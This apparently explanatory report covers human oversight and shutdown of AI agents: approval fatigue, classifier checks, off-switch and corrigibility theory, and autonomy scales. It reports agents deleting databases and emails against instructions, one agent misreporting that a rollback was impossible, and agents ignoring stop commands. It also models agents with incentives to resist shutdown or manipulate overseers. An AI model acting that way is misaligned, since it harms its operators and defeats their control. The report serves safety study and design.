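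Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this share grows as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes that difference as small.

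This can be sound supervision, because a developer who has learned where an agent tends to go wrong may do better by watching and interrupting at those points than by answering a prompt for every command. But the figures would be the same if experienced users had grown careless and interrupted mainly because they were giving the agent more ambitious tasks. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the change may come from people gradually adjusting the settings to suit themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of trust.

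For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Fifty-seven per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so checking an agent's results and checking its actions seem to be separate habits. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by using more safeguards.

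Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This suggests that people check more when they have something concrete to look at, although a survey cannot establish the cause. The respondents reported their own behaviour and were not a representative sample of developers.

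### Four hundred proposals a day

None of these figures measures how many harmful actions people stop. Suppose the refund agent proposes 400 refunds a day and 4 of them are harmful. A perfect clerk would approve 396, or 99 per cent, while a clerk who never reads anything would approve all 400. An approval rate of 97 per cent would mean 12 refusals a day, which might include all 4 harmful refunds or none of them, so one can infer little from that rate about the quality of supervision.

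The catch rate matters much more, and Anthropic has tried to measure it. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

If $N$ is the number of proposals, $h$ the harmful share and $c$ the catch rate, the expected number of harmful refunds that go out is

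$$N \times h \times (1-c)$$

If the clerk catches 17 per cent of harmful refunds, about 3.3 a day get through (400 × 0.01 × 0.83). If she catches 5 per cent, 3.8 get through, compared with 4 if there were no clerk. Over a five-day week she answers 2,000 prompts and stops, on average, between 1 and 3.4 of the 20 harmful refunds. At 20 seconds a prompt, this takes her about 11 hours. To let through no more than one harmful refund a week, she would need to catch 95 per cent.

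The harmful share is invented, and the catch rates may not apply to refunds. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer who was, or a clerk responsible for the shop's money. The lower catch rate late in a session is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check.

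In that check, called auto mode, a second model reviews each consequential action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It caught 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only 6 commands that it missed, so adding their approval would have raised the rate to 89.6 per cent. However, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 risky actions from real sessions at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

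A shop that adopted such a check would still control the rules the second model applies, but a person would no longer approve each payment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner, who found that current systems often force users to choose between repeated approvals and automated reviews they cannot inspect. Programmers can also let the agent work without prompts inside a sandbox, an isolated area where its actions cannot affect anything else. Anthropic reports that this cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent. A sandbox would not help with refunds, because a payment has to take effect outside it.

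### A game of asking and checking

In the cases so far, the harness decides when to involve a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies what happens when the agent decides. At each step, a trained model proposes an action, and the agent either takes it or asks the human. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or check. If the agent asks and the human checks, the human can keep the proposed action, replace it or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. The human cannot override an agent that chooses to act, because the paper models situations where forced intervention is impossible or impractical.

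Their main result is that, under certain assumptions, if the agent does at least as well by acting as by asking, the human does not lose by it. The proof is short. Write $V$ for the total reward that each side expects, $\pi_A$ for the agent's way of choosing and $\pi_H$ for the human's. The first assumption is that the game is a potential game, in which both rewards contain a common part $\Phi$:

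$$V_A = \Phi(\pi_A,\pi_H) + U_A(\pi_H), \qquad V_H = \Phi(\pi_A,\pi_H) + U_H(\pi_A)$$

$U_A$ depends only on the human's behaviour, so the agent cannot influence it. If the agent does no worse after switching from asking to acting, $\Phi$ cannot have fallen. The switch could still reduce $U_H$, the other part of the human's reward. The second assumption, the ask-burden assumption, rules this out by requiring that $U_H$ does not fall when the agent stops asking. Neither part of the human's reward then falls.

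Designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one that subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small costs for asking and checking. In one of their experiments the penalty is 50 and each small cost is 0.1. Applied to a refund that has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and a clerk whose checks never fail, these numbers give the following expected costs, which the agent and the clerk share:

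| | Clerk trusts | Clerk checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Agent asks | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The best combination by far is for the agent to ask and the clerk to check. But if the clerk has stopped checking, asking only makes the outcome worse, and if the agent has stopped asking, so does checking. Neither can improve the outcome alone, so the top left cell, where the agent doesn't ask and the clerk doesn't check, is stable too. The theorem still holds there, because it compares two choices by the agent while the human's behaviour stays fixed, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent and the clerk will end up in the safe cell.

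The result also depends on how good the checks are. If the clerk catches only 5 per cent of harmful refunds, asking and checking costs 4.95 instead of 0.2, hardly better than not checking. And the agent's interests may differ from the shop's, for example if its training rewards finishing tasks. Overman and Bayati show that if each side's reward differs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ when the agent switches to acting, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that is 400 times $\kappa$.

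In their experiments, the two sides learned to cooperate. One test used 144 simulated tasks with tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and held back 30 for evaluation. After training, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations, and the human side checked in 99.8 per cent. In safe situations, the figures were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. However, a language model played the human, and the simulation was built so that asking and checking always led to a safe next step. That is not guaranteed when a real person has to answer hundreds of prompts a day.

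## Stopping an agent, taking over and undoing its work

Suppose the clerk notices that the agent has been refunding kettles because of a harmless seam in the lid, and she wants to switch it off. That could mean asking the model to stop, having the harness halt the agent, taking over the open complaints herself, or reversing the payments that have already gone out. An operator may have only some of these powers.

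Asking an agent to stop works only if the model cooperates. The clerk's message "stop refunding kettles" enters the context, but the model may still produce another refund call. Halting doesn't need the model's cooperation, because the harness stops running its calls, but it works only if the agent can't alter or bypass the harness. The clerk can also take over without the model's cooperation if she has her own access to the order database and the payment system, although she may have to rely on the model's account of what it has already done. Reversing the agent's work depends on outside parties, such as the shop's bank, and on whether anyone kept a copy of what the agent changed.

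### Requests that look like commands

Users can't always tell whether they are halting an agent or only asking it to stop. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Its *FAQ* lists twenty English phrases, including "stop", "please stop" and "halt", that abort the current task when sent as a complete message. By default, any other message sent during a task reaches the model only after the current tool calls have finished. "Stop refunding kettles" is therefore only a request, and the model doesn't receive it until any payments already in progress have finished. Users can change this default so that every new message aborts the task.

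Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes an agent that people address in chat threads. Certain words that begin with an exclamation mark trigger a fixed action, such as restarting a stuck session, instead of a normal turn by the model.

A real halt can still be incomplete. To end a background process, OpenClaw's users have to ask the agent to run the command that kills it, so this part of the halt again depends on the model. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), a September version resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart. This is useful after a crash, but a task may also continue when a user restarts the software to end it.

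Emergency controls may therefore have to reach beyond the agent's own processes. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests restricting network access and cutting the connection between an agent and the computers that run its model. The shop could also revoke the agent's payment credentials, which would block refunds even from a forgotten process. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends testing such measures in a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. Estimating how often a stop would fail takes repeated trials.

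### Whether a stop arrives in time

A stop prevents harm only if it takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible. Measured from the moment the agent begins the harmful action, the condition is

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military systems, proposes a similar standard, under which accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires.

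Suppose the agent approves a wrong refund at 14.00 and the bank sends the day's refunds at 18.00, which gives the shop 240 minutes to cancel it. The clerk checks a chart of refunds once an hour, so she may need up to 60 minutes to notice the problem. She then takes 10 minutes to read the complaint and 2 minutes to send a cancellation, which the payment software takes 1 minute to carry out. This adds up to at most 73 minutes, so she is in time. If the agent approves the same refund at 17.15, she has only 45 minutes and may be too late. If the shop pays by instant transfer, the money may be gone in ten seconds, and only requiring approval before payment could have stopped it.

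Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. In this example, the clerk has to cancel the payment itself, since halting the agent would only prevent the next one. Halting the agent is still worth doing when the errors come in a series. With instant transfers, an agent that pays a wrong refund of 90 euros every three minutes would cost the shop 2,160 euros in 73 minutes.

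An operator may have only seconds to stop an agent. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, made a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The call also destroyed the backups because they were on the same storage volume, as SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* explains. The whole episode took nine seconds. A person watching the screen might have needed three seconds to notice, four to decide and two to press a stop button, and the harness might have needed one more to halt the agent, for a total of ten. Even a faster response would have failed once the agent had sent the call, because Railway's servers carried out the deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes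 PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Since nobody can reliably react that fast, the operator has to lengthen the time before the harm becomes irreversible. If Railway had kept deleted volumes for a day before erasing them, PocketOS would have had a day to get its data back. Separate backups beyond the agent's reach would also have let the company restore its data, although it would still have lost some hours of service and any data newer than the last backup.

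Noticing a problem can also take far longer than all the other steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. A faster stop button would not have helped, because the break-in had ended six days before the detection. By contrast, when the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during its own evaluation on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review.

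### An agent that ran on while its user typed "stop"

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed her agent's mistake as it happened but intervened too late. In February 2026 she connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her main email inbox after weeks of good results on a less important test inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

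AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that she repeatedly sent commands to stop and that, by her account, the agent had lost her original instruction when the harness compacted its context, the same kind of failure Chen observed in his experiments with compaction. Her messages from the phone did not stop the agent either, and only ending the program on its host computer did.

It is unclear why the messages failed. A test version numbered 2026.2.24, one day after Yue's post, expanded the list of phrases that abort a task, with additions including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). If Yue's messages weren't on the earlier list, the harness may have passed them to the model as ordinary requests instead of halting the task. The public record of the incident rests mostly on her own posts, and the database says only that the agent attempted to delete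 emails. The incident still illustrates why an operator should test a stop command before connecting an agent to anything valuable.

### Taking over a half-finished task

When an agent is stopped, someone usually still has to finish the job. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user also takes control of the work. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, lets the user take control of the browser, while Cocoa, a research system, lets the user take over single steps of the agent's plan. Operator also has a watch mode for sensitive sites such as banking and email, in which the user must supervise directly and the agent stops taking its regular screenshots.

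Many of these systems show the agent's steps in sequence, so the user can follow them live or read them afterwards. OpenClaw's September version also lets users of some models correct the work before the current response finishes, so they may not need to take over.

Feng and colleagues note that a takeover also depends on what happens to actions in progress. The software could abort them at once, finish the current step, or roll back recent ones. Buyers may not find out which it does until they try the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded emergency stops, approval requirements and monitoring for 30 deployed agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. It did not test the agents' behaviour, so an entry can show that a developer claims to offer a stop, but not that the stop works.

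Suppose the harness halts the refund agent after it has promised a customer 40 euros and sent the payment call, but before the payment is confirmed. A clerk who takes over without knowing whether the payment went through could pay the customer twice or close the case with the refund unpaid. She needs to know what the agent was trying to achieve, which actions it completed, which are still in progress, and what it promised. She should check the payments in the bank's records, because the model's summary may be wrong. She also needs access to the same tools and enough recent practice to settle the complaint without help.

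Programmers can make this easier by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment software reject a second payment with the same number. The agent also needs an update if it later resumes the case, because the model may otherwise read a history that ends with an unpaid refund and produce the payment call again. Designers therefore need to plan for handovers from the agent to a person and back. An ISO/IEC specification on the controllability of AI systems treats control transfer as a separate process.

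### Undoing what the agent has done

Whether an operator can undo an agent's action depends on the systems the agent acted on. The shop can cancel a refund that is still pending at the bank, but once the money has arrived, the shop may have to ask the customer to return it. The shop can correct an order record if it kept the old version. If the agent sent an insulting email, the shop cannot reverse its effect on a customer who has read it.

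An agent may be wrong about whether its actions can be undone. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. Operators who test recovery in advance don't have to rely on the agent to tell them whether a rollback will work.

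### Why a trained agent would accept being stopped

An operator can halt an agent without the model's cooperation only while the agent cannot interfere with the harness. A more capable agent with wider access might be able to interfere, so researchers also study whether it would have a reason to. In experiments, some models have continued with a task after being told to stop.

Training for task completion can explain this behaviour without a drive to survive. In Zee News' *AI goes rogue*, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury explains that systems trained to complete goals may treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle, and calls this "a design and training problem". She also objects to calls for a single off switch, because they divert attention from the tools and credentials that agents receive but don't need. For example, PocketOS's agent found an access token with unlimited powers in an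 unrelated file.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point about idealised agents. A system may resist being stopped even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. A refund agent whose only goal was to close complaints would therefore have a reason to avoid being stopped. The cause of the resistance matters little to a clerk whose stop command has failed, but it affects the remedy, because developers can change what they reward in training.

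### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what objective would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure how much a particular action is worth to her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

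Suppose a refund is worth +10 to the shop if the complaint is genuine and −20 if it is fraudulent, and the agent estimates a 0.6 probability that it is genuine. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. Switching off is worth 0. If a perfectly informed clerk decides, she allows the good refund and stops the bad one, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. An agent designed to maximise expected value for the shop will therefore let her decide.

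Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide whether to switch it off than by acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks its action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision carries information about the action. A random shutdown would carry no such information, so the agent would have no reason to allow it.

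Real clerks make mistakes. If the clerk makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the refund is good or bad, the value of waiting in this example falls to

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 20 \times e = 6 - 14e$$

The next table compares this agent with one that is 90 per cent sure the complaint is genuine.

| | 60% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
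| Wait, clerk never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Wait, clerk errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Wait, clerk errs 25% of the time | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Wait, clerk errs 50% of the time | −1 | 3.5 |

The less certain agent should wait unless the clerk is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, in which case it should switch itself off. The more certain agent should bypass the clerk if she is wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time. A completely certain agent would defer only to a human who is never wrong.

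Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta$ at 10, the clerk stops a good refund 27 per cent of the time and allows a bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.4 to the less certain agent and 6.3 to the more certain one. The more certain agent would again do better by paying at once.

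Of a clerk's two kinds of mistake, only stopping good refunds gives the agent a reason to bypass her. If she approves everything, waiting for her leads to the same result as paying at once, but she also provides no protection.

More uncertainty about what a human wants makes an agent more willing to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much makes it less useful, because it can no longer propose sensible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

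The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. A larger limitation for present agents is that the game assumes the robot aims to benefit the human, which training does not guarantee. The game describes the incentives of an ideal design, and we can't use it to predict what the shop's agent will do when the clerk sends "stop".

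### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already argued that uncertainty was not enough. In its example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. The agent may discover that drugs do, and would then resist any attempt to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty doesn't help because the mistake is in the objective the programmers gave it, which the agent does not question.

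"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction, and lists four conditions. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates. If an agent that handles refunds delegates the refunds for kettles to a second agent, a halt command must stop both.

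The paper then tries to design an objective for an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious solution is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is to choose the size of the second reward. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can also give up 1 point of its work to influence the programmers, which makes a press either unlikely (10 per cent) or likely (90 per cent). Its expected rewards are as follows:

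| Reward for shutting down | Agent doesn't interfere | Agent makes a press unlikely | Agent makes a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is 2, the agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button, while if it is 20, the agent gains by getting the button pressed and might even do harm so that its programmers want to shut it down. The agent has no reason to interfere only when the reward for being shut down equals the reward for continuing. Making the two rewards equal is an approach known as utility indifference.

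An indifferent agent still does not meet all four conditions, because it has no incentive to maintain a shutdown mechanism that it needs only after the button is pressed, or to avoid creating other agents that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues knew of no objective that met all their requirements. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that could reach its own button would then press it. The paper acknowledges that such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, but argues that this problem is not so serious.

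### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) turned part of this idea into a definition that let them prove guarantees. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. It must be obedient, meaning it always shuts down when the human requests it. It must ensure vigilance, meaning the human always requests a shutdown when, on the information she has, continuing would be worse than stopping. And it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral welfare level of zero.

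Their first result is that such an agent benefits the human, or at least does not harm her on average. Let $U$ be the value of what actually happens and $U_0$ the value if the agent shuts down. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant human requests a shutdown and the obedient agent complies, so the outcome is the same as stopping. In all other cases, the outcome is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over all cases, and using caution for the last step, gives

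$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_0] \ge 0$$

Carey and Everitt's second result concerns a human whose preferences change. They call an agent non-obstructive if, even after the change, she does at least as well with it as she would if it were shut down. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive for every change that leaves her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

An agent that guesses correctly when to stop, but doesn't follow instructions, is not under its operator's control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out from her reaction what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It shuts down whenever it should, so she gets what she wants for now, but it would fail her if she came to care mainly about whether it obeys her. A refund agent that ignored the clerk but always stopped when stopping was best would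 have the same defect.

The guarantee is demanding because it depends on the particular human as well as the agent. A clerk who catches 5 per cent of harmful refunds is not vigilant, so the proof doesn't apply to the shop's agent, even if that agent always stops when told to. Designers also can't calculate vigilance or caution exactly without knowing the human's true values, and if they knew those, they could program the agent to pursue them directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or training that favours small and reversible effects. None of the three earlier methods they analyse reliably produces a shutdown instructable agent. But people can test for shutdown instructability more easily than for corrigibility without access to the agent's internals, because the definition concerns what an agent does rather than what it intends.

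A cautious agent does not make itself indispensable. If the refund agent stored its open complaints in a form that no clerk could use, it might obey every command to stop and still be too disruptive to switch off. Carey and Everitt therefore argue that an agent being shut down should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user, rather than just become inactive.

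## Classifications by the human's place and by level of autonomy

A shop can limit its agent, approve its actions, watch it and sometimes stop it. People tend to shorten such an arrangement to a phrase such as "human in the loop" or a number such as "level 4". These labels are easier to compare when applied to the same example. Suppose the refund agent pays claims of up to 100 euros by itself and passes larger ones to a clerk, who decides them. The clerk also sees each payment as it happens and can halt the agent at any time.

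### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if she approves each consequential action, on the loop if she supervises and may intervene, and out of the loop if she takes no part while the system acts. The shop's clerk is on the loop for refunds of up to 100 euros and in the loop for larger ones.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the term "human in the loop" to three fields, each of which gave the human a different role. In aviation, the human prevents harm when the automation goes wrong. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, such as an attack. In machine learning, the human gives feedback that developers use to train a model. A clerk who approves a refund may fill all three roles with one click, but the roles make different demands on her. Someone who labels training data can take a week over one example because nothing happens in the meantime,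 but this work doesn't protect anyone while a system is running.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find one of the earliest drawings of such a loop in work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan on remotely operated machines. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and a person can join this circuit to monitor or reprogram it. Wilson and colleagues argue that the loop metaphor suits robots but not systems that make decisions about people, because the outcome of a decision doesn't normally flow back to where the information came from. This is less true of agents, since the harness sends the model the result of each call. But the result may not reach the clerk, who may never learn whether a refund she approved was deserved.

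The terms also leave unclear which loop they refer to. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, part of a training tool for the UK's Ministry of Defence, illustrates this with a radar-guided missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which finds and intercepts the target with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance. Similarly, the shop's manager is in the loop when she decides each month whether to keep using the agent, but not when the agent judges a cracked lid. The same text lists other variants, such as "over the loop" for strategic oversight without detailed control and "after the loop" for review once the work is done.

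*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) adopts a distinction by Natarajan and others between human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decisions and the AI assists, for example by summarising a complaint before the clerk settles it. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI drives the process and people step in selectively. If the shop uses an AI-in-the-loop system, it should check whether the clerk decides better with the summaries than without them, and whether she relies on them too much. If it uses a human-in-the-loop system, it should mainly check the agent's own decisions.

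An agent that consults a clerk only about large claims has a human in the loop by Cheng and Cheng's definition, but the Ministry of Defence's guide uses that label only for systems that need human input at every stage. A supplier who promises a "human in the loop" could therefore mean either.

### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers had begun to grade automation long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, and proposed ten levels. In the shortened form that later researchers usually cite, applied here to refunds, they are as follows:

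| Level | What the system does about a complaint |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the clerk decides and pays |
| 2 | Lists all possible responses |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if she approves |
| 6 | Gives her a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her if it decides to |
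| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to her |

The refund agent is at level 7 for payments of up to 100 euros if the shop uses instant transfers. If the bank sends refunds only at 18.00, the clerk can cancel a payment before then, which is closer to level 6. The agent is the same in both cases, so its level depends partly on when the bank sends payments.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore ask which functions to automate and how far to automate each. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For refunds of up to 100 euros, the shop has automated all four to a high degree. For larger claims, the clerk chooses, but the agent may still have read the complaint and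 interpreted the photograph. If it mistook a seam for a crack and she sees only its summary, she will base her decision on that mistake. Dividing the work by function shows that her decision depends on the agent's earlier work, which the term "human in the loop" leaves out.

### Driving levels and the conditions they hold under

The best-known scale is standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering association, which defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, and the system provides at most warnings and brief emergency help. At levels 1 and 2 the system helps with steering, speed or both, while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 the system drives and can also bring the car to a safe state without human help. At level 5 it can do this on all roads and in all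 conditions that a human driver could manage.

Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an operational design domain, the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A shuttle on a single fenced route and a taxi that serves a whole city may both be at level 4, so the number means little without the domain. Once the manufacturer specifies the domain, others can test the claimed level and know when it no longer applies, for example in heavy snow.

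By analogy, the refund agent is at level 4. A driver at level 3 may have only seconds to respond, but an undecided complaint can usually wait until morning, so leaving it unpaid is a safe state. The shop could also specify a domain, such as complaints in English about household goods, worth up to 100 euros and handled by one particular version of the model. Software can check the amount and the version. But the boundary that matters most to the shop is whether a complaint resembles those it tested, and software can't check this reliably because customers can write anything.

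Zheng and colleagues, who assess ability and permission separately, have a different objection to borrowing from driving: such scales often merge the two.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* deals with this by leaving ability out of the definition. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each of their five levels gives the user a different role, with its own controls. They classified the example systems in June 2025. The table's last column applies the levels to refunds.

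| Level and role | Controls | Example systems | Refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User plans the work, and invokes the agent or approves its actions | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth | Drafts a reply when the clerk asks |
| L2, collaborator | Either side can hand over control; both see the progress | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym | Checks the order while she studies the photograph |
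| L3, consultant | User gives detailed feedback and requests changes | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent | Asks how generous to be, then handles the case |
| L4, approver | User approves consequential actions and can set the conditions for asking | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin | Pays small refunds and refers large ones |
| L5, observer | User can read logs and press an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist | Settles every complaint by itself |

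Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels to show that the level is a choice. The agent has the same model, tools and computer each time, and the user makes the same request for a report on generative AI's effect on the US economy. At L1 the agent suggests search queries while the user does the research. At L2 the two divide the work, and she can edit or take over the agent's part at any time. At L3 she can pause the agent and ask for changes, but she may have no way to take over. At L4 the agent picks a format for the report and asks her to confirm it, where an L3 agent might have asked what she wanted from it. At L5 the agent delivers the finished report without asking anything.

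Feng and colleagues use "operator" to mean a user at L1, who directs most of the work. Elsewhere in this account, the operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, so the shop is the operator at every level. OpenAI also has a product called Operator, which is an L2 agent.

The roles also don't fit the shop exactly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the shop is the customer, but the clerk approves large refunds. Their example assumes that the same person makes the request and gives the approval. If the clerk counts as the user, the refund agent is at L4 rather than L5, because it refers large claims to her.

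### Autonomy certificates

A buyer or another developer can't easily verify that an agent stays at its stated level. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that specifies the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for a revised submission. If the model, tools or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though renewal might be faster for minor updates.

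Feng and colleagues suggest that certificates could also help developers combine agents. If every agent in a system is at L1, they all wait for instructions, while agents that are all at L5 may communicate too little for anyone to steer or debug the system.

One proposed test of an agent's level of autonomy is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving and rejecting, then more actively in each round until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its level.

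This procedure doesn't quite measure the autonomy that they define. Suppose the shop requires 90 correct decisions on 100 test complaints. One model gets 82 right alone and 93 with a clerk's approvals, so it is at L4. A better model gets 94 right alone, so it is at L5, although in the shop both would refer the same large claims to the same clerk. The evaluation measures the least help an agent needs to pass, not how much help it is designed to request. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) explicitly uses a measure like the evaluation's, defining an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which it still reaches a chosen success rate. That level changes with the model, even when the level set by the agent's design stays the same.

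### The same class with a different model

For refunds of up to 100 euros, the shop's agent has these classes:

| Scheme | Class |
|---|---|
| Place in the loop | Human on the loop |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7, with instant transfers |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High automation of all four functions |
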